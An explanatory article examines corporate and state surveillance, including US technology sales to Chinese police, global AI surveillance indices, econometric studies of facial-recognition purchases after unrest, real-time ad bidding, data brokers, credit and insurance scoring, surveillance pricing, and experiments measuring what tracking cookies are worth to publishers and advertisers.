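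An Associated Press investigation, republished by Fortune (2025), concluded that American technology companies had "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state over 25 years, selling billions of dollars' worth of technology to police, government bodies and surveillance companies. *The Uyghur Reader*, a digest from the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP), lists IBM, Dell, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Thermo Fisher among the companies the AP named. The products included predictive policing platforms, DNA kits and AI-powered cameras. According to leaked emails cited in *Takeaways from AP's investigation*, the agency's own summary reposted by Value The Markets, IBM's agents in China sold its i2 analysis software throughout the 2010s to police in Xinjiang, where the government has detained Uyghurs en masse. IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions"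 and said that misuse of old systems today would be outside its control.

The leaked papers are good evidence that the sales happened, but "designed and built" is a stronger claim, because a firm that sells a database or a chip has not necessarily designed the system that uses it. *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022) describes American firms more narrowly, as "particularly instrumental" in providing the hardware underneath surveillance technology. This fits better with Chinese procurement records, which contain thousands of contracts with Chinese companies that assemble the finished systems.

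The most recent study of these records, Mishel Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026) for the Washington research group C4ADS, traced the supply chains for digital surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It concluded that all four have the same basic architecture, with procurement networks designed to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls. Kondi found the government and company records by searching for phrases common inside the security system, such as "Eliminate Unseen Threats". Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, put their number at more than 300,000. Purchase records are unusually direct evidence of what officials wanted, but they don't show how well the equipment worked after delivery.

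### Counting the buyers

The best-known international counts are by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. His *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) used news reports, company websites and other public sources on 176 countries, and found that at least 75 governments used AI for surveillance. Of these, 64 had facial recognition, 56 had "safe city" or "smart city" platforms, which combine cameras and other sensors in a single control room, and 52 had smart policing, which includes software that tries to predict crime. Chinese companies supplied technology in 63 countries, Huawei alone in 50, and American companies in 32. Fifty-one per cent of advanced democracies used such systems, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies.

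Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers. He recorded only whether a country had documented AI surveillance, so a single city's trial counts as much as China's entire network. The 51 per cent figure partly reflects how much democracies publish, since their journalists can report on police contracts and their governments often have to disclose them. IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the index misjudged the gap between China and Western democracies, where use is far lower, and misidentified the key companies in some countries. Feldstein revised parts of the work in response.

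His later edition, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022), raised the total to 97 of 179 countries. Some of the increase comes from a wider definition, because this edition added social media monitoring, which he found in 38 countries. It covers only systems that state authorities deploy in public, and excludes cameras in shopping malls and hospitals, as well as automated passport gates.

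In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, Feldstein and Kot (2023) counted at least 74 governments that bought commercial spyware or digital forensics tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. Spyware secretly takes data from a phone or computer, while forensics tools extract data from a device that police have seized. They classed 44 of the governments as autocracies and 30 as democracies, and 56 of the 74 bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. The count leaves out equipment that monitors whole networks and tools that states make for themselves, such as those of the NSA's hacking unit, Israel's Unit 8200 and their Chinese and Russian counterparts. Secrecy makes these state-made tools hard to count.

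None of these figures can be used to calculate what share of all surveillance systems companies built. The spyware inventory includes only governments that bought from a firm, so a state that wrote all its own hacking tools would not appear in it. The AI index omits the systems that companies run for themselves, including shop cameras, credit files and the advertising trackers that Zuboff describes. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count Huawei's installations in 50 countries as one system or 50, and whether a village camera and Google's search logs should count equally.

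The phrase "as often as" therefore has no numerical support, but the evidence does show that companies commonly design and supply the equipment even when a government orders its use. Buying from companies was probably the only practical option for many governments, since few could write software that breaks into a modern phone. If the original claim means that companies choose the targets of police surveillance as often as governments do, the cases above count against it, because the FSB and the Chinese police choose their own targets. Pinkerton's clients also chose theirs.

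### Do protests lead governments to buy more?

Government orders also change what companies build. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition and authoritarian rule strengthen each other in China. They collected 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts, from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies.

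Their unit of analysis is a prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and its surroundings, in a given quarter of the year. In simplified form, their first equation is:

AI contracts next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes permanent differences, such as Shanghai always buying more than a poor inland city. The quarter effect removes anything that changes across the whole country at once. β then measures whether a prefecture buys more than usual after having more unrest than usual. The estimate of about 0.20 means that a rise of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in purchases the following quarter. Based on the study's averages, that is about 18 more episodes of unrest and less than one extra contract. Purchases rose only slightly before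 unrest and much more in the quarter after it.

This still might not be cause and effect, because a local factory closure, for instance, could both bring people onto the streets and change the police budget. The economists therefore used the weather to find unrest that had an accidental cause. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in one city may keep its residents at home while the residents of a dry city go out. The storm presumably has no other effect on how many cameras the police order three months later. An algorithm chose the most useful predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations with unrest elsewhere, and the economists re-estimated β using only the unrest that these predicted. The new estimates were larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

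Political scientists have become suspicious of this method. It works only if weather affects purchases solely through unrest, and storms also damage crops, delay building work and change what police do. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 potential violations of that condition. The direct effects of weather are often large enough to overturn published results, according to a summary on the political science site Poliscidata. Mellon's argument applies to weather studies in general. In its defence, *AI-tocracy* reports that adding controls for local income and government revenue hardly changed the estimate, and that weather on its own did not predict purchases. The algorithm divides the data at random, and across 100 random divisions the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the simple figure of 0.20 than to the larger one. It is reasonable to believe that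 unrest led to more purchases, but the effect was probably nearer to the lower figure.

### Did the cameras work?

Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in prefectures where the police already had more AI. Directly comparing unrest in prefectures with more and less AI would be misleading, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in weather favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the effect was about 0.69, a quarter smaller. Facial recognition that schools, hospitals and public banks bought had no such effect, so the result does not simply reflect competent or modern local government.

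Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but cameras and police AI together cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by more than half. In the same regression, a larger combined stock of cameras and AI went with more unrest in average weather. Prefectures that expect trouble may buy more equipment, so this is not evidence that cameras cause protests, but it does make the total effect on unrest less certain. The police also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The Stasi could not have made this change, because its methods needed somebody to listen to each tape and read each letter.

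The data on unrest come from news reports in a country that censors the news. If AI helped officials suppress reports of protests, it would seem to prevent protests that it had only hidden. The economists reply that the authorities do not generally censor news of local unrest, and that their totals are similar to those of Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. They add that the results hold separately for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. This does not fully remove the concern, since Radio Free Asia also depends on news getting out.

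Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, note that, according to the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests, public dissent in China has continued to rise as digital surveillance has spread. In 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns grew into open criticism of the national leadership. Wage theft, land seizures and pollution give people reasons to protest even when organising becomes riskier. Even so, there may be fewer protests than there would have been without surveillance. Beraja and colleagues themselves say that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI.

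### What the contracts did for the companies

The economists then studied how politically motivated contracts affected firms. They defined these as contracts signed by a public security body in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. In the two years after its first such contract, a firm released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers, such as visual recognition for shops. Firms that won these contracts had not been growing faster than other firms beforehand.

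Winning any government contract in a tense city might help a firm, for instance through its political connections. The economists therefore compared these firms with others whose first contract in a similarly tense place was with a body such as a school or hospital. The firms with police contracts still released more commercial software, though the gap was no longer statistically significant in one version that also allowed for the size of the firm and its contract. The commercial result is also weakened by the software that sorted products by type of customer, which was right only 72 per cent of the time. The economists think that access to police data is part of the explanation, since a firm that trains its software on millions of faces for the police can use what it learns in products for shops. The firms also released more software for storing and managing large amounts of data after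 winning police contracts.

If they are right, some of the cameras that a Chinese shop buys from a private company exist partly because of police spending. Foster and McChesney made a similar argument about American military spending and the early internet. A company's product can depend on the state's money and data even when the state never handles it, which is another reason why a simple count of company-built and state-built systems would mislead.

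### Exports

Companies that won these police contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to begin exporting. That is a large increase, since only about 1 per cent of firms with such contracts exported at all, but it rests on few cases. A follow-up paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), examined the international market. The economists checked Feldstein's sources, searched company websites and news reports, and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had the most, at 250, followed by the United States with 215, and together they accounted for less than a third of the total. The deals include sales between companies, which may be subcontracts for a government. The list depends on firms announcing their sales, and American firms may keep quiet about selling to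 autocracies, but the main results hardly changed when the economists left out American deals.

Their main finding is that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, especially from China, relative to how much other advanced technology, such as robots, they buy. In absolute terms, strong democracies made more import deals, averaging about 18 each, compared with between eight and nine for autocracies and weak democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies made more deals with Chinese suppliers, averaging 2.2 each compared with 1.6 for strong democracies. They made fewer with American suppliers, averaging 0.8 compared with 2.4.

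Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, while strong democracies did not. Purchases of other advanced technology did not rise in the same way, which makes it less likely that troubled governments were just buying more of everything. The quality of political institutions declined more broadly over the same years, but this may have caused the purchases, resulted from them, or both.

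Carrozza and colleagues think the technology matters most for these buyers. China spent decades building neighbourhood committees, local police stations and networks of informers before it added facial recognition. A government without that network can now buy many of the digital parts as a finished package, often sold as a "safe city". Interested governments include Myanmar's military junta, but also those of Sri Lanka, Indonesia and the Philippines.

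## How does personal data become money?

Police forces buy cameras and facial recognition with public money, but companies have to earn back what they spend on recording people. They can use the records to sell advertising or to decide what each customer pays, sell the records to other firms, or turn them into scores for lenders and insurers. Advertising brings in by far the most money, and much of it is sold in auctions that finish before a web page has loaded.

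### One page load

Suppose the man with the sore knee blames his running shoes. One evening he looks at a new pair on a shop's website and leaves without buying. The page contains code from an advertising company, which stores a cookie (a small file with a random number in it) in his browser. The company now has a record that the browser with that number was used to look at those shoes.

The next morning he opens a local newspaper's website to read a football report. While the page loads, the newspaper sells the empty space at the top through real-time bidding, an automatic auction in which advertisers bid to show an advertisement to a particular person. His browser contacts an ad exchange, the company that runs the auction, and the exchange sends out a short message called a bid request. The request contains the address of the page, the size of the space, the type of device, a location that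 may be a town or an exact position, and a number that identifies the browser. Some requests also carry labels such as "interested in running".

The exchange's number for his browser differs from the advertising company's because each company can read only its own cookies. The two companies have usually matched their numbers beforehand through cookie syncing. When he visits a page that contains the exchange's code, the code sends his browser to the advertising company with the exchange's number, and the advertising company stores that number beside its own. Phone apps can skip this step because every company with code in an app can read the same advertising identifier. Matching often fails because Safari and Firefox block other companies' cookies by default, and iPhone apps have had to ask permission to use the identifier since 2021. Bidders then use the page, the location and any other information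 that might help them recognise him.

The exchange sends the request to dozens, and sometimes hundreds, of companies at once. Most are buying agents, known as demand-side platforms, which may each act for thousands of advertisers. An agent's software looks up the number, estimates how likely the man is to respond to its clients' advertisements and replies with a bid, usually within about a tenth of a second. Most of the agents have no data on him and bid very little. The shoe shop's agent has the record from the night before and bids half a cent. It wins, and his browser fetches an advertisement for the shoes he looked at.

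In most auctions the winner now pays what it bid. The newspaper receives only part of that half cent, because the agent, the exchange and the firm that manages the newspaper's advertising space each take a share. The accounting firm PwC traced spending by large British advertisers in 2020 and found that publishers received 51 per cent of it. PwC could not trace another 15 per cent to anyone.

The losing bidders pay nothing, but they also receive the page address, the location and the identifier. Exchanges generally forbid them to keep this data, but an exchange cannot see what a company does with the data it receives. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, accused the data broker Mobilewalla of collecting people's data from auctions that it had not won. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla gathered more than 500 million advertising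 identifiers with precise locations, from auctions and other sources, in two and a half years. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, estimated in 2022 that the industry sent out data about the average American through these auctions 747 times a day.

### What one view is worth

The shop's agent can work out how much to bid from three numbers:

value of showing an advertisement = chance of a click × chance of a purchase after a click × profit per sale

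Suppose the shop makes $40 on each pair of shoes. If it knows nothing about the person, it might expect a click 0.1 per cent of the time and a purchase after 2 per cent of clicks. Showing the advertisement is then worth 0.001 × 0.02 × $40, or $0.0008. Someone who has already looked at the shoes might click 0.4 per cent of the time and buy after 5 per cent of clicks. Showing them the advertisement is worth 0.004 × 0.05 × $40, or $0.008, which is ten times as much. The shop's agent bids less than this, half a cent, to leave the shop some profit.

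The record of the man's earlier visit is therefore worth up to $0.0072 to the shop, the difference between the two figures, each time it can show him an advertisement. The prediction is still poor, since a view by someone like him leads to a purchase once in 5,000 times, compared with once in 50,000 for a stranger. Advertisers can make money from predictions that are nearly always wrong about the individual if they buy a great many views.

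The formula also overstates the effect of advertising, because it counts every purchase that follows a click, including those the man would have made anyway. Someone who spent the previous evening looking at the shoes might well have gone back to buy them without the ad. Economists have run experiments to measure how much the data adds to sales and revenue.

### Platforms that keep the data

Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sell advertising on their own services differently. The shoe shop sets what it is willing to pay for a click or a sale, and either describes the people it wants to reach or leaves the choice to the platform's software. Meta then runs the auction on its own computers. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by its estimate of the chance that this person will respond, adjusts for the quality of the advertisement and shows the one with the highest total. If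 5 per cent of people who click go on to buy, a click is worth $2 to the shop. If the shop bids $2 and Meta estimates a 0.4 per cent chance of a click, the bid counts as $0.008, the same figure as before. But here Meta makes the prediction, and the shop receives clicks and a statistical report, without a list of the people who saw the advertisement.

Many shops also send their own data to Meta by putting its code on their pages, so that Meta can tell which of its users went on to buy. This data helps Meta predict who will buy shoes, including from the shops' competitors.

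A platform has good reason to guard its records, since any company with a copy could make the predictions itself. This gives the man some protection, because fewer strangers receive his location than in the open auction. But a single company then holds a file that covers far more of his life, and he cannot easily avoid that company by choosing a different newspaper.

Most of the money goes to the platforms. Google earned $294.7 billion from advertising in 2025, 73 per cent of the $402.8 billion in total revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported. The advertising figure is the sum of the first nine months, from a summary by Game Industry Library (2025), and the fourth quarter, from James Sharp's *Alphabet announces Q4 fiscal year 2025 results*, a copy of the company's release. Meta (2026) reported $196.2 billion from advertising, 98 per cent of its revenue.

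| Advertising business | Revenue in 2025 | Where the advertisements appear |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search and other | $224.5 billion | Search, Gmail, Maps and Google's app shop |
| YouTube | $40.4 billion | YouTube |
| Google Network | $29.8 billion | Other companies' sites and apps |
| Meta | $196.2 billion | Mainly Facebook and Instagram |

Google Network is the part of Google's business closest to the newspaper's auction, and Alphabet pays most of Network's revenue to the sites and apps that carry the advertisements. In the second quarter of 2026, Network revenue fell 1 per cent to $7.3 billion while search revenue rose 17 per cent to $63.3 billion, according to PPC Land's *Google Search ads gain 17% to $63.3 billion while Network drops 1%* (2026). In the third quarter, Google showed 14 per cent fewer advertisements on partner sites than a year earlier, according to the quarterly filing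 cited in Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Other firms also run exchanges, so the Network figures cover only part of the open market.

Prices have been rising as well. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026) reports that Meta's advertising revenue grew by 26 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $63.06 billion. Meta showed 10 per cent more advertisements and charged 14 per cent more for the average one. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Google's revenue from search and its other services rose by 12 per cent, to $63.35 billion. Rijo attributes that growth to 8 per cent more clicks and a 4 per cent higher price per click. Better predictions would raise prices, but so would stronger competition between advertisers. Some of Google's revenue still comes from simply matching advertisements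 to search terms, as it did in the company's early years.

### The data brokers

A shoe shop has records only of its own visitors. To learn more about them, or to find people like them, it can buy data from a data broker. Brokers take records from property registers, court files and, in many American states, voter rolls. They also buy data from shops' loyalty schemes and app makers, collect it from advertising auctions and trade it with one another.

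The difficult part is deciding which records belong to the same person. Suppose a voter roll lists an Anna Kowalski, born in 1984, at 12 Mill Road. A supermarket's loyalty scheme lists an A. Kowalski at the same address and has her email address. A shopping app has the same email address and her phone's advertising identifier. The street address links the voter to the supermarket customer, and the email address links the customer to the phone. The broker can now attach a name, an age and a list of grocery purchases to the phone's movements.

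Companies that don't want to share email addresses often exchange hashes, which are codes computed from each address with a standard formula. The same address always produces the same code, so two companies can still match their customers. When records have no email address in common, brokers guess which ones belong together. For example, two devices that use the same home internet connection every night probably belong to one household, but not necessarily to one person.

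The best official description of data brokers' products is still a 2014 FTC report, for which the agency ordered nine brokers to answer its questions. One had sorted nearly every American consumer into some of its 3,000 categories, including "Rural Everlasting" for single people over 66 with little education and little money. The nine brokers earned about $426 million in 2012, including $196 million from marketing products, $177 million from products for checking identities and detecting fraud, and $52 million from "people search" sites, where anyone can look up an old friend or a former partner.

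Individual records are cheap. In 2023 researchers at Duke University found brokers who would sell data on members of the American armed forces for as little as 12 cents a person. The records included names, home addresses, health conditions and finances. The researchers bought some of the records through an Asian web address to see whether sellers would mind a foreign buyer. Brokers also sell to government agencies.

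Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the whole trade in personal data. Market research firms publish estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars a year but rarely explain what they count. Company revenues allow a firmer comparison. The three large credit bureaus, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, sell marketing data alongside credit files. Their combined revenue, which includes a good deal of software and other business, was about $17 billion in their 2024 financial years, less than a twentieth of what Google and Meta earned from advertising in 2025. Most of the money in behavioural data goes to companies that keep the data to themselves.

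### Scores

A lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to repay, and a credit score condenses the applicant's raw file into one number that indicates this. The gain to the lender can be large. Suppose 100 people each ask to borrow $1,000. The lender makes $100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses the full $1,000 on each default. If it lends to everyone and eight people default, it earns $9,200 from the other 92 and loses $8,000, which leaves $1,200.

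Now suppose a score picks out the ten riskiest applicants, and five of the eight defaulters are among them. The lender turns those ten away. It earns $8,700 from 87 good borrowers and loses $3,000 on three bad ones, leaving $5,700. That is $4,500 more than it would make without the score, or $45 per applicant, far more than anyone would pay to show the same people an advertisement. But the lender also turns away five people who would have repaid, and it has little reason to find out who they were. Solove compared people in this position to Josef K.

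Insurers use scores in a similar way, and they can draw on records that people do not know exist. In March 2024 the New York Times described how insurance had gone up by 21 per cent for Kenn Dahl, an American who drove an electric Chevrolet. He asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file and received 258 pages, which listed 640 trips that he and his wife had made over six months, with times, distances and instances of hard braking and sharp acceleration. The car's maker, General Motors, had passed on the data. According to the newspaper, the company's yearly revenue from such sales was only in the low millions of dollars. This was a tiny part of its income, but drivers could face much higher premiums as a result. General Motors later stopped the sales and accepted a five-year ban on giving drivers' data to credit reporting agencies.

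Fraud scores do more for the people they cover, because an honest customer gains when the bank stops a thief. When someone pays by card, the bank's software compares the payment with the cardholder's habits, including the place, the time, the device and sometimes how the person types or moves the mouse. But a shop can also record mouse movements to guess how badly someone wants a product, and the customer cannot tell whether the shop is doing that or checking for fraud.

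### Surveillance pricing

Surveillance pricing means setting a person's price from data about that person. It can earn a seller more than charging everyone the same price. For example, one customer might be willing to pay up to $10 for a product and another up to $6. Ignoring costs, the seller earns $10 at a single price of $10, because only the first customer buys. At $6 both buy and it earns $12, the most it can earn with one price. If it can charge each customer the most they would pay, it earns $16. The extra $4 comes entirely from the first customer, who would otherwise have paid $6.

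Personal pricing doesn't always hurt customers. If one customer would pay $10 and another only $4, the best single price is $10, and the second customer goes without. With personal prices, the seller earns $14 and both customers get the product. Whether personal pricing helps or harms poorer buyers therefore depends on what the single price would have been, which outsiders seldom know.

The seller also has to guess well. In the original example, suppose it estimates that the customers would pay $9 and $7. The first buys at $9 and the second refuses, so the seller earns $9, less than the $12 it would have earned by charging both $6. This is a strong reason to collect more data before trying personal prices, and also a reason to start with discounts. A shop can charge everybody $10 and send a $4 voucher to the customer who would pay only $6. It still earns $16, but the second customer sees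 the voucher as a gift and the first doesn't know about it.

The most thorough official inquiry into surveillance pricing began in July 2024, when the FTC ordered eight firms that supply pricing tools and advice to retailers to hand over information, according to McCarter & English's *FTC Surveillance Pricing Study Finds Personal Data Is Used*. In January 2025, staff published initial findings based on documents from six companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the findings showed that retailers frequently use personal information to set tailored prices, from a person's location and demographics "down to their mouse movements on a webpage". In one of the staff's examples, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of her search results.

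That example is hypothetical, as are all the others in the staff's paper, according to the law firm BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025). *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, notes that the published version is heavily redacted and makes no judgement about whether anyone broke the law. The FTC (2025) describes the findings as initial. Khan promised a final report but lost the chair three days after publication, when the US administration changed. The documents are good evidence that firms sell tools for personal pricing, but they give little idea of how many shoppers have paid more because of these tools. The thermometer example also concerns which products a shopper sees, and the price of each thermometer could be the same for everyone.

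Outside tests have found this steering to be much more common than personalised pricing. When researchers for the European Commission checked 160 online shops and travel sites in 2018, more than three in five changed the order or choice of products according to what they knew about the visitor. Prices for identical products differed in only 6 per cent of comparisons, and the typical difference was under 2 per cent. Some sellers have clearly used personal data to set prices, but their methods tend to be crude. The dating app Tinder once charged Americans $9.99 a month for its paid version if they were under 30 and $19.99 if they were not, which required knowing only their age.

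The best-known recent test for surveillance pricing is harder to interpret. In December 2025 the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative and the magazine Consumer Reports published an experiment in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the products appeared at more than one price, and the highest price was as much as 23 per cent above the lowest. Instacart replied that the differences were random and did not depend on shoppers' personal data, and it ended its price tests later that month. If Instacart's account is correct, this was not surveillance pricing, although a random test is also the natural way for a seller to find out what different kinds of customer will pay.

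Delta Air Lines drew similar criticism in July 2025 after telling investors that it used AI to set about 3 per cent of its domestic fares and aimed to reach 20 per cent by the end of the year. When senators objected, Delta said that it did not set individual fares using personal data. Neither company's critics have shown otherwise.

A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and surveillance pricing in August 2026. *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions* (Nordqvist, 2026), which reported on the hearing, noted that regulators, researchers and businesses still had no agreed definition of surveillance pricing. Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on the definition. Any shop that tailors its loyalty offers does it if personal vouchers count, but there are few proven cases if only a different listed price for the same product counts. New York now makes sellers tell customers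 when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, which may produce better evidence than tests by volunteers.

### Why ordinary companies now want their own data

Software that predicts clicks is a form of AI, and Alphabet says AI has been foundational to its advertising business for more than a decade. But until recently only large companies could afford to do much with their customers' records. For example, a chain of garden centres with 20,000 loyalty card holders might earn an extra $1 a year from each of them by aiming its offers better, or $20,000 in all. An analyst who could work out those offers might cost $80,000, so would not be worth hiring. If an AI system could do the same work for $5,000, the chain would gain $15,000 a year from the same records.

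*How AI Is Changing What Companies Know About Their Customers* (Friess, 2026), a November 2026 article in TIME magazine, reports that AI is making consumer data more valuable to businesses. In it, Callie Schroeder of EPIC, an American privacy group, says that sorting large amounts of data once took many people and a lot of time, and that a company had to decide in advance how to organise the data and what it was for. She says AI can go through it so quickly that these limits hardly apply.

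Members of loyalty schemes agree to let shops record what they buy. *Loyalty Data Is Now AI's Favorite Currency* (2026), from the payments and retail trade publication PYMNTS, describes companies using AI to turn purchase histories and preferences into predictions of what customers want. Trade publications tend to report such projects enthusiastically, and a prediction makes money only when somebody buys something they would not otherwise have bought, or pays more for it. Still, AI has made customer data cheaper to analyse. This includes emails, reviews and recorded phone calls as well as till receipts, because language models, AI systems that can read and summarise text, can now work through them. So a garden centre that used to delete old customer records to save storage now has a reason to keep them.

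## How much is behavioural data worth, and does it change what people do?

In the shoe example, an advertisement was assumed to be worth ten times as much to the shop when shown to a man who had already looked at the shoes as when shown to a stranger. Economists have estimated the real difference by how much less a website earns from an advertisement when nobody can track the visitor, and their figures range from about 4 per cent to more than half. Zuboff's theory depends on a large difference, because she attributes the spread of tracking to the profits from prediction. She also thinks that firms can use behavioural data to steer people, a separate claim that needs different evidence.

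### What tracking is worth to a newspaper

Since 2010 Americans have been able to refuse behavioural advertising through an industry scheme called AdChoices, by clicking an icon on an ad and opting out on a website. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du, examined the records of an ad exchange. People who had opted out accounted for only 0.23 per cent of American ad views. Ads shown to them brought in 52 per cent less than comparable ads shown to other people, a loss of about $8.58 in advertising spending for each American who opted out.

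Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, reached a much lower figure. They had a week of advertisement sales from May 2016 for 60 newspaper and magazine websites owned by one media company, and knew whether each visitor had a cookie. Advertisements sold for an average of $1.18 per thousand views with a cookie and $0.74 without. But visitors without cookies were more likely to be using phones, where advertisements sold for less. The economists gave more weight to unusual cases, such as phone users who did have a cookie, until the two groups resembled each other. They also adjusted for the website, the advertisement and the advertiser. These changes narrowed the gap to $1.02 with a cookie and $0.93 without.

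Those averages imply that a cookie raised revenue by about 9 per cent. The 4 per cent in the study's summary comes from a version of the analysis that uses the logarithm of revenue, which gives less weight to a few very expensive advertisements. Johnson, Shriver and Du's figure measures the fall without tracking rather than the gain from it. A 52 per cent fall is equivalent to a 108 per cent gain, compared with 4 to 9 per cent in the other study.

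Much of this gap probably comes from what each team held constant. A cookie can bring in a bidder who would otherwise have offered almost nothing, such as the shop whose shoes the man had looked at. Marotta and colleagues adjusted for the advertiser's identity, which removes some of that benefit from their estimate. Their sample also came from a single company with many fashion and lifestyle magazines, where an advertiser can infer a good deal about the reader from the page itself. The opt-out figure may overstate the benefit, because people who refuse targeted advertising tend to be more technically sophisticated than others, and advertisers may have other reasons to bid less for them. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2023), in *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, analysed 42 million views across 111 publishers and found prices 18 per cent lower when tracking was unavailable, a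 figure between the other two.

Ravichandran and Korula (2019), in *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue*, avoided the problem of who chooses to block cookies by using Google's systems to switch them off for a small random share of visitors over 96 days. Average revenue from these visitors fell by 52 per cent across the 500 largest publishers, and by 62 per cent for news sites. Both researchers worked for Google, which had an interest in the result, but later work by outsiders also suggests that publishers earn less without cookies.

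In 2024 Google randomly assigned some users of its Chrome browser to keep their cookies, lose them, or lose them and receive Google's replacement, a set of tools called Privacy Sandbox. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) oversaw the test. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) used it to study 200 million views on more than 5,000 websites and found that publishers lost 29.1 per cent of their revenue without cookies. According to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*, the version published in 2026 put the loss at about 35 per cent, and at 66 per cent in the European Union. Privacy Sandbox recovered only about 4 per cent of the lost revenue. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped fund the research, but random assignment makes it hard for a sponsor to influence the result.

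Other companies ran their own tests on the same browsers. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) concluded that publishers earned around 30 per cent less per view without cookies, even with the replacement tools. The ten outside firms with comparable figures reported losses of 20 to 50 per cent, according to PPC Land. Google (2024) had reported smaller losses of 20 and 18 per cent in its two systems for publishers. In April 2025, Google gave up its plan to remove cookies.

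All these experiments removed cookies for only a few people, so advertisers could move their money to the people they could still recognise. That would exaggerate the loss, because advertisers could not do this if all cookies disappeared. Apple provided a rough test of the longer-term effect when it blocked other companies' cookies in every iPhone browser in September 2020. Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues*, compared iPhone and Android advertisements on several hundred American websites. Prices on iPhones fell below those on Android, then caught up by about June 2021. Meanwhile, advertising prices on desktop computers, where advertisers could still find many of the same people, rose by an average of 3.7 per cent before that gain also faded.

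Acquisti worked on both this study and the 4 per cent estimate. The result again suggests that publishers need tracking less than the industry says, but it covers the price of each view, not a website's total income. Android may also be an imperfect comparison, since advertisers leaving the iPhone could have pushed Android prices up. Kircher and colleagues think iPhone prices recovered because the industry found other ways to track people. If so, publishers kept their income partly because Apple's users gained little privacy.

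Tracking can also cost publishers money in the long run. A wine merchant who cannot track readers has to buy space where wine drinkers gather, perhaps on an expensive newspaper's food pages. Tracking lets the merchant reach the same readers through an ad network on a cheaper website. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) argues that behavioural targeting may therefore reduce some publishers' income. An experiment that removes cookies for a few months cannot detect this effect, because the newspaper has already lost the wine merchant. Taken together, the evidence suggests that tracking now probably adds between a third and a half to the price of an advertisement on the open web, but that publishers as a group would lose less than this if tracking ended for everyone.

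### What it is worth to a shop

Advertisers care about customers who would not have bought without the advertisement, and clicks are a poor guide to how many there are. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) counted these additional customers for more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. For a small part of each campaign's audience, the researchers made Meta's software look for people likely to click instead of using the advertisers' data to look for likely buyers. Meta can predict clicks from activity on its own services. The researchers also withheld the advertisement from some users at random to measure its effect on purchases.

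The median cost of winning an additional customer was $38.16 with the shops' data and would be $49.93 without it. That is 31 per cent more, so the same budget would win about a quarter fewer customers. Small advertisers would lose more than large ones. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the data matters especially to sellers of niche products, who might otherwise find it hard to compete with mass-produced goods. A maker of shoes for people with very wide feet, for example, cannot afford to advertise to everyone.

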